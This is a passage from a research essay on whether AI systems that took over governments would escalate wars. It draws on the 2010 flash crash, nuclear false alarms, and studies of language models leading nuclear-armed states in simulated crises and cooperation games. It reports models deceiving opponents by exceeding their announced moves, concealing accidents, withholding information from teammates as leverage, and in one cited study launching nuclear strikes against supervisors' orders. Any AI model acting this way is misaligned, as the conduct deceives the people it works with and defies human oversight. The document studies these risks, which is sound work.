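A binding agreement could remove some of this pressure if all the leading countries joined. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence. Hours later, Burnham told the same meeting that he wanted a single set of global principles. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not Britain, had backed a separate proposal led by Norway and Finland. Accepting limits would reduce the United States' lead in AI, while countries that are behind would give up little.

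## Does machine speed make escalation worse?

Escalation is a step by one party that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict. Human governments often take hours or days to decide on such a step, but AI rulers might take seconds. That speed could make conflict more dangerous in three ways: outsiders would have less time to intervene, rulers would have less time to check a warning, and more disputes might arise each year. The amplification argument's premise about speed, A4, covers only the first two.

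### Less time to step in

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading was heavier. Within 13 minutes it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and outstanding offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

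At 2:45:28, the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped the fall in these contracts by pausing trading for five seconds, during which traders could place or cancel orders but not complete a trade. Contract prices then stabilised and had nearly recovered by 3:08. In the meantime, some individual shares fell further, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

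*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the 2010 crash as a feedback loop, in which each agent's actions change what the others do next. Such loops can also lead to wars, but flash crashes are unusual because they happen too fast for human overseers to react. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as before it. These traders and the other intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

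In 2020 the research organisation RAND published a wargame in which players commanded autonomous forces in East Asia. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an unmanned cargo ship. It also shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

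RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans could not tell what the blockade was for, and China may have thought that attacking unmanned craft carried little risk because nobody would die. The game was a single exercise whose outcome depended on its players, so it shows one way a conflict could escalate but not how likely that is.

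According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. War between AI rulers could fit that description, although human deaths would provoke only a ruler that cared about them.

### Less time to check a warning

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported five American missile launches and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the officer on duty recalls that there was no rule about how long he could think before reporting a strike. Radar operators told him they saw no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. He reported a malfunction anyway. He later put the odds that he was right at 50–50, and he learned that he was right only 23 minutes afterwards, when nothing had exploded.

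Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that Petrov doubted the United States would attack with only five missiles and knew that the warning system was new. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov probably did not prevent a war single-handedly, since several levels of command above him would also have assessed the alarm. Soviet plans at the time also called for retaliating only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

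Extra time helps only if someone uses it to question the warning. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs how a faulty 47-cent chip made American displays show 200 incoming missiles, and later 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines about two minutes after the first false reading. A minute later, the main warning centre reported that no sensor had detected anything, yet the alert took 33 minutes to end. Three days later the fault recurred and crews started their engines again, although the military already knew that the system was producing errors. The procedures were based on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute, and having people in charge did little to correct it.

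An AI ruler could consider more explanations in a second than Petrov could in 23 minutes, but thinking faster does not make evidence arrive sooner. Suppose a ruler thinks an alarm has a 50% chance of being real. It has two other independent sensors, each of which detects 90% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no attack. If one of them detects nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to 10%. If the other also detects nothing, it falls to about 1%. The ruler needs enough time to receive both readings, however clever it is.

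The value of a ruler's speed therefore depends on the speed of the weapons it faces. Thinking fast is an advantage when a missile takes half an hour to arrive, but if an attack could disable the ruler's computers in a second, it might have to respond before another sensor could confirm the attack.

Human leaders are already losing time to make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) explains that they traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide what to do. New hypersonic weapons use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, which can cut this to less than ten minutes. Leaders under such pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first few days, but leaders had time to discard them. Deadlines also seem to affect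 how current AI models behave in simulated crises.

### More disputes in a year

A simple model with invented numbers can separate the speed of a dispute from its danger. A dispute starts at step 3 of a ten-step ladder. Each move takes it up one step with probability *q* or down one step with probability 1 − *q*. The dispute ends when the rulers settle it at step 0 or when it becomes a catastrophe at step 10.

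If *r* = (1 − *q*)/*q*, the chance of catastrophe is (*r*³ − 1)/(*r*¹⁰ − 1), except when *q* is exactly 0.5, where it is 3/10. The results for three values of *q* are:

| Chance of stepping up (*q*) | Average number of moves | Catastrophe in one dispute | Catastrophe in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13 | 4% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 21 | 30% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 21 | 72% | over 99.9% |

Speed does not appear in the formula. At *q* = 0.4, an average dispute lasts 13 days if the rulers make one move a day and 13 seconds if they make one move a second, but the chance of catastrophe is 4% either way. A small change in how readily rulers step down has a large effect. Raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 makes catastrophe about 17 times as likely.

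However, faster rulers might have more disputes. If human governments had ten serious disputes in a century and AI rulers had ten in a year, the AI rulers would face the same 35% risk in one year that the humans faced in a hundred, even if they were equally restrained.

AI rulers could offset this by being more restrained. With a thousand disputes a year, a *q* of 0.16 would keep the annual risk just below 1%. They might have fewer disputes than that, since thinking faster does not create more borders to dispute. But they might deal with each other constantly over computing power, electricity and intrusions into their networks. Frequent dealings could also make them more careful, as in Proto and colleagues' experiments, where high scorers cooperated more when another round was likely.

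### When speed changes the odds

The model assumes that *q* stays the same however fast the rulers move. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, show how that assumption can fail. They measured how three language models responded to falling prices and news, then built a simulated market with agents that traded in the same way. In a simulated crash like the one in 2010, the price fell 9.2% without these agents and 17.3% with 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model, which often sold when it was losing money.

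When those agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price fell by 35.9%. They sold sooner during the crash, which probably left bargain hunters less time to buy and steady the price. Speed could likewise raise *q* in a dispute if rulers could retaliate before anyone could calm them down.

Wang and Saxena then added two automatic safeguards. One froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, and the other stopped any agent from trading once its losses passed a limit. With both in place, the fall was 9.2% even with the faster agents. The safeguards started quickly because neither had to wait for a language model's output, and the freeze lasted long enough for the selling to subside.

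Badly designed safeguards either did nothing or deepened the crash. The pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs in which a fake headline set off the selling. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, which pulled down the average price that the rule used as its benchmark. A stop-loss rule, which sells automatically once the price falls far enough, turned 400 of 450 shocks into price drops of more than half, because each sale triggered others. For AI rulers, an automatic ceasefire after heavy losses might work like the trading freeze, and automatic retaliation like the stop-loss rule.

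The comparison with market crashes has limits. Traders can profit by buying during a crash, which helps stop it, but there may be nobody who profits from calming a war. A market can also recover the same day, while deaths in a war are permanent.

### Checks without outsiders

The usual worry about machine speed is that people won't be able to intervene. In the ladder model, suppose people end half of the disputes that reach step 8, as soon as they reach it. At *q* = 0.4, this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 4.2% to 2.1%. If disputes moved too fast for people to notice, the chance would stay at 4.2%.

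After a takeover, people could not stop the AI rulers even if the rulers took a month over every move, so slowing them down would not restore human control. Safety would depend on the rulers' own tendency to back down and on any slower checks they built for themselves. Speed might matter after a handover if people kept a working power to halt a war, since they would need time to use it.

Even one check could make a large difference. Suppose *q* is 0.5, but the rulers have agreed to pause at step 7 and review the evidence, after which they move down a step four times out of five. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 30% to 16%.

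A singleton would have no rival to attack it during such pauses, but competing rulers might fear a first strike while paused. They could agree to pause together if each could verify that the others had stopped.

AI rulers might also remove checks deliberately to make their threats more believable. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, which could pass launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker if a nuclear attack cut off the leadership. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and the public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. They found some inconsistent evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective when a machine would carry it out. If AI rulers responded similarly, removing safeguards could pressure an opponent to back down, as throwing away the steering wheel does in the game of Chicken.

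### Peace at machine speed

Speed could also help rulers end disputes. Suppose one ruler's drone strays across a border because of a software fault. The two rulers could share its flight records, confirm the fault and send the drone home before either moved any forces. Human governments might spend hours working out what happened. Faster assurances and corrections would lower *q*, so each dispute would be safer even if there were more of them.

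Some experts expect similar benefits for human leaders. Messmer argues that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to de-escalate, and that AI could help verify treaties. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, also thinks AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. Schwartz and Horowitz note that more accurate warnings could mean fewer missed attacks as well as fewer false alarms. But they warn that people may trust a computer too much, and that there is little real data on nuclear war to train it on.

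The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* reports that some experts at RAND workshops hoped a very reliable future AI could save people from bad decisions under pressure. RAND's researchers thought such an AI was far off and that the years before it arrived would be especially dangerous. Researchers in RAND's wargame study expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals of de-escalation. That judgement predates today's language models, and it matters less if the rulers on both sides are AIs.

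Attacks may speed up more than assurances, because a promise to stop helps only if the other side can verify it. Unless rulers set up ways to verify such promises before a crisis, their weapons could be faster than their diplomacy. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly expects AI to make escalation outpace diplomacy among human states, but says that better communication and warning tools could offset or even reverse the damage to states' ability to de-escalate if they deploy these tools in time.

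### Faster weapons in human hands

AI Frontiers argues that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war. The danger comes from arms races, mistakes about what rivals can do, and weapons that leave leaders less time to think. It also argues that AI will not start a nuclear war itself, because political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives, and voters would punish any who tried. American law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

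*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is less confident that every nuclear state will keep AI out of launch decisions. The Soviet Dead Hand system is a precedent for automating them, and a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to follow it. The paper accepts that delegation could make decisions more rational. The two arguments are compatible for now, because today's leaders may refuse to delegate while a more desperate successor might agree to it.

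AI Frontiers' argument is strongest for the period before AI rule. It offers little reassurance about AI rulers, which would already hold the power that AI Frontiers expects human leaders to keep. AI Frontiers also warns that rival military AIs will probably first meet in a real conflict, because no state wants to reveal what its systems can do. AI rulers that came to power during such a rivalry would have little peaceful experience of each other to help them judge whether the other side would back down.

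## How do current models act when they lead nuclear-armed states?

Since at least 2024, researchers have had language models lead or advise nuclear-armed states in simulated crises. The share of simulations in which the models choose nuclear weapons ranges from almost none to almost all, sometimes for the same model, so the rules of each test matter as much as the percentage it reports.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues let five models act for rival nations. All five escalated to some degree, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they answered differently when the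 scenario changed.

### Payne's crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much longer contest, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself. In each game, the two sides led invented states loosely based on the superpowers of about 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

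Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

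Each model led a state 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The table gives the share of those 14 occasions on which it reached each level:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 actions were conciliatory, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. The models sometimes became less violent, but they never conceded anything, even when they were losing.

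After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time.

When a model played against itself, the outcome depended heavily on which model it was. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Each had good reason to believe the other's threats, but this did not prevent the escalation. In a different scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

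### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It also lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with deadlines.

In one of those games, two states were competing for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after 15 turns would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, so it launched a tactical strike and won.

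The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. One told the leader that the enemy was about to launch and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another warned that defeat would end the regime, so "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the briefings cannot be fully separated. But he mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which no deadline was enforced and GPT-5.2 stayed restrained, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

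Only Gemini deliberately chose full strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. GPT-5.2 reached the same level twice, both times by accident. Payne's program had a 5–15% chance of replacing each nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. It described those strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the program turned them into an attack on cities.

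The program imposed accidents at random, and at least one happened in 18 of the 21 games. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* instead describes them as cases in which models chose to exceed their own reasoning.

Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their opponents, but none did. Some planned to exploit seeming reckless, and opponents tended to treat accidents as deliberate aggression. An opponent might not have believed an explanation anyway, since a deliberate attacker could offer the same one. Still, these games give little reason to hope that AI rulers would quickly clear up each other's mistakes.

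### What the 95% figure counts

Reports of the study disagree about how often the models used nuclear weapons. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that they launched nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. The headline of King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the 95% figure to signalling, which includes threats and demonstrations. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported tactical nuclear use in about 75% of games.

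Payne's paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of 21 games (95%), and that at least one side reached the level he labels tactical use in the same number of games. Live Science's figure is close to 76%, the average of the three models' individual rates. That average is lower than 95% because a game counts towards the 95% even if only one side reached tactical use.

The 95% figure for tactical use is probably too high. It includes every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats against cities rather than attacks. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to one of these threats would count as having used a nuclear weapon. The same problem affects the rates for individual models.

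Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. If these were in three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later, the true share of games with nuclear use would be 17 out of 21, or 81%. In a blog post, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all the games. It seems safe to say that models used them in most games, but the exact figure of 95% is uncertain.

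### The same kind of choice as a single question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, reports far lower rates of nuclear use. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

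In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

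Gemini chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. This may be partly because the models could only choose whether or not to cooperate. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

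The models' answers were often inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, and on 24% of prompts they were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. Most of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from these split prompts. If a model this inconsistent led a nuclear-armed state, whether a crisis turned nuclear would depend partly on chance.

The country a model advised affected its rate of nuclear threats and use more than the wording of the prompt did. In otherwise identical situations, the average rate across models was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. When the prompt also said that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a possible strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five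 models.

Jensen and colleagues do not treat the differences in the models' answers between countries as bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some answers for China cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. An AI that took over a government might therefore continue both that state's disputes and its way of making threats.

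### Why the two studies differ

Repetition alone could account for much of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions in each. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, Gemini's rate in the benchmark, 45% of games would include at least one nuclear strike. The share of games with a nuclear strike will therefore be much higher than the share of answers that choose one, even if the models behave in the same way.

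In a real contest the decisions aren't independent, because each move changes the situation the other side faces next. The benchmark's scenarios don't change in response to a model's choices, and nobody retaliates. Payne's models remembered their opponents' recent moves, including broken promises, and could fall into a cycle of threats and counter-threats.

Payne's models were also competing for territory. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained some, and a large enough lead ended the game. A threat against cities gained its full value only once either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring rewarded nuclear use. Fighting wore down both armies, but the side with more territory still won. The benchmark, by contrast, has no score, and a model loses nothing by recommending restraint.

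Neither test gave the models much chance to reach a compromise. Payne's list included concessions but no treaty that would divide the territory. The benchmark left out conditional offers, private messages to the other side and requests for more information. Both tests therefore excluded most of the settlements that, under the bargaining theory of war, might have been better than fighting.

Some evidence suggests that AI models' goals and options strongly affect whether they use nuclear weapons. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by Dustin League and William Dawson, describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which AI players could propose any move and set their own aims. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used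 nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives of the game rather than from the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other explanations. Even so, their result is a good reason not to treat Payne's rates as a fixed property of the models.

More realistic scenarios may also produce more limited wars. Leo Keay's RUSI article *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to occur when a side was about to lose the conventional war, and it was usually limited. Stalemates and pauses were more common than decisive victories. But Keay's procedure required the model to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, which might have encouraged restraint.

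Panda and Reddie offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). Models learn about nuclear strategy from published texts, which contain much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the same model can be restrained in one test and aggressive in another.

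### A strike with no risk

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models, some of them newer than Payne's, to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with a rival that had no nuclear weapons. The instructions said that the state's leaders expected to win, that a launch would win the contest immediately, and that the rival could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics.

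Touchent varied how much the state needed the strike. In one version it would lose without launching, in another the two sides were level, and in the third it was certain to win anyway. Five of the models launched in most runs of every version, including the one in which a launch gained nothing. The three Claude models were more selective. These are their launch rates in English, with 30 runs for each figure:

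| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

Opus is the most capable of the three models and Haiku the least. Opus never launched when the strike was unnecessary, as the restraint argument would predict, but when its side was losing it launched nine times as often as Haiku. Greater ability seems to have made Opus's use of nuclear weapons more purposeful rather than simply rarer, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

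Language also made a large difference. When Touchent wrote the prompt in Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40% to zero when its side was already winning and from 93% to 17% when the sides were level. The language in which the model reasoned mattered most. In a separate test with Sonnet's side already winning, Touchent gave it the English prompt and told it to write out all its analysis. Sonnet launched 93% of the time when it had to reason in English and 37% of the time when it had to reason in Japanese.

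Sonnet's Japanese reasoning often mentioned matters the prompt left out, such as the moral cost of killing millions of people. In the English runs where its side was already winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent cautions that the moral language may not have caused the restraint, since a model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

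Sonnet launched more than twice as often when it was required to reason at length. Without that instruction, it launched 40% of the time in the same English scenario. Touchent thinks deliberate analysis in English strengthened the model's focus on finding the winning move, which under the game's rules was to launch.

GPT-5.2 appears in all three of the main studies, so its results give the clearest picture of how much the test matters:

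| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | under 2% of escalation answers |
| Touchent, in English | 100% of answers |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Payne's figures may include some threats and a game contains many decisions. But it would be wrong to call GPT-5.2 peaceful or warlike without saying what it had been asked to do.

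### Skill without restraint

These models are far from superintelligent, and developers have already released stronger ones. They were also role-playing, so no real person could die. The nuclear policy researcher Tong Zhao, quoted by Jacobs, suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. A superintelligent ruler with its own datacentres at risk would presumably understand them much better, and would probably also be better at recognising a test.

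Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models are informative about the models but not about how human leaders would act in a nuclear crisis. This is a serious objection to using the games to plan for human wars, but it matters much less here because the question is how AI would behave. The difficulty is generalizing from these models to much more capable ones.

The experiments show that strategic skill does not necessarily bring restraint. In Payne's games, Claude predicted its opponents best, won most often, and reached the nuclear level most often. It built trust by keeping its word when little was at stake, then went further than it had announced in most of its more extreme moves. On one turn, it noted that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation but still threatened the enemy's cities.

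In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often recognised that opponents were taking advantage of its restraint, but it remained restrained and lost. Payne suspects that this restraint came from training that rewards models for answers people consider harmless, though he cannot verify this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, GPT-5.2 held back because of a trained preference rather than superior foresight, and a deadline was enough to overcome most of that preference.

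*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including some built to reason at length before answering. The models took catastrophic actions without being told to, sometimes launching nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger.

These results count against the simple belief that a sufficiently clever AI would be reluctant to use nuclear weapons whatever its goals and situation. They don't refute the full restraint argument, which depends on what a ruler would lose in a war. Payne's scoring mostly left those losses out, and Touchent's rules removed all risk to the attacker. In such games a more intelligent player might escalate sooner, because escalation wins.

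Payne's games also suggest how competition could put the wrong AI in power. A government that chose an AI leader by its record in these games would have picked Claude for crises without a deadline and GPT-5.2 for crises with one, and both models won by being ready to escalate.

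## Do more capable AI agents cooperate better?

If the restraint argument is right, cooperation should rise with capability, as it did among the students who played long repeated games. The results for language models are much less consistent. Some newer models cooperate more sensibly than older ones, while others hardly cooperate at all. A model's training often seems to matter more than its capability.

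### Paying into a common fund

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a fund that benefits everyone. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a language model play this game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. Each agent received another 20 tokens, which it could keep or, if it had joined a group that allowed this, spend on rewarding or punishing other members.

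If all seven agents are in the same group and nobody rewards or punishes anyone, an agent finishes the round with these totals:

| | Other six contribute everything | Other six contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent contributes 20 | 52 | about 25 |
| Agent contributes nothing | about 67 | 40 |

An agent always gains by contributing nothing, because each token it puts in returns only about 0.23 tokens to it. But if all seven agents contribute nothing, they get 40 each instead of 52.

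The four models that answered without reasoning at length first, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, always contributed more than five tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, contributed five or fewer 69% of the time, and o1-preview did so 51% of the time. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. That was correct, but the researchers had deliberately given the models no goal.

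More reasoning did not always mean smaller contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed an average of 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest. Without punishment, agents at the highest setting would have earned about 47.5 tokens each per round. But they punished one another so much that they averaged only 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. This result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run, and all of these models are now old.

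### When helping is free

Agents in that game can benefit themselves by free-riding. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed this incentive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. They gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and tasks that required pieces held by other agents. Agents could request pieces and send copies without penalty, and the researchers told them to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed and sent everything others requested completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

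Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Yadav and colleagues found no significant correlation between performance and general capability across all eight models, though a test on eight models could easily miss a moderate correlation.

A group might do badly because its agents won't help or because they can't do the work. To separate the two, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered all the requests, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could clearly do the work. When the program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the opposite problem, reaching 86% when it only had to answer requests but 26% when it had to make them.

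In 39% of its private notes, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote like this. o3-mini's results are harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but reached only 17% of the maximum when the program made the requests. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to unwillingness, but the change in how requests arrived may also have confused it.

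When agents received a small reward for each piece they sent, worth a tenth of a task's value, o3's output nearly tripled. Spelling out the best procedure doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

These results are some evidence against R3, the premise that more intelligent rulers more reliably find the better alternative. The better alternative was obvious and required no sacrifice, and the instructions pointed towards it, but o3 behaved as if it were negotiating. A ruler that had come to power through hard bargaining might make the same mistake with a neighbour that only wanted to share flood warnings.

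### Do better reasoners follow the incentives?

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate societies, discusses a possible explanation for the mixed evidence, which is that better reasoning may make a model more likely to do whatever its stated incentives reward. More capable models would then cooperate less in games that reward cheating and more in games that reward cooperation. If so, capability alone would favour neither peace nor war, and much would depend on the situation AI rulers faced.

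The best support for the idea that more capable AI agents cooperate better comes from *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compared three older models with three newer ones that reason before answering (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). In a game where cooperating earned more whatever the other player did, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time, sometimes because they were trying to match a partner who had cheated.

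The researchers also had the models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The newer models cooperated about as often overall as the older ones (52% to 57% of the time, compared with 43% to 57%), but they were better at understanding when cooperation would benefit them. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with exploitative ones. They also cooperated 62% of the time with partners the researchers had described as cooperative, and 42% with those described as competitive.

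In the last round, a player can cheat without fear of retaliation. With a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always cheated then, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Both models understood the game, so the difference probably reflects what each had learned to value. De Melo and colleagues point out that the newer models differ from the older ones in their training data and safety training as well as in reasoning. The models' partners also followed fixed rules, whereas a rival ruler would adapt.

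The incentive explanation does not easily account for o3, which withheld information even though its instructions rewarded sharing. Where the explanation does hold, it is not always reassuring, because a ruler in rapid decline can have a real incentive to attack. *Same Method, Different Task* also cites a 2026 study by Willis and colleagues in which newer models produced worse outcomes for their societies when individual gain took priority over collective benefit. Capable AIs serving selfish governments might do the same.

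### Cooperation as a habit

Many models cooperate even when they have little strategic reason to. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several models with human players. People cooperated 56% of the time when they kept the same partner but only 28.5% when their partners changed, because they had less chance to build trust. Most of the models cooperated more than people did and did not cooperate less when partners changed. One Qwen model cooperated in every round, and two other models cooperated more with changing partners than with fixed ones.

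According to *Same Method, Different Task*, researchers usually attribute this extra cooperation to training that makes models helpful. Cooperating out of habit could be safer than cooperating out of calculation, because the habit might persist even when cheating would be advantageous, but it is only as dependable as the training that produced it.

Models are trained differently, and how often they cooperate varies a great deal. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were fairly similar at coordinating with a partner and at competing, but in games that tested cooperation, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

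Some of Affonso's results support the restraint argument. Larger models tended to cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Nano. However, the cheaper models played both each other and fixed programs, while the nine most advanced models played only fixed programs, usually once per combination. This difference in opponents may explain some of the gap.

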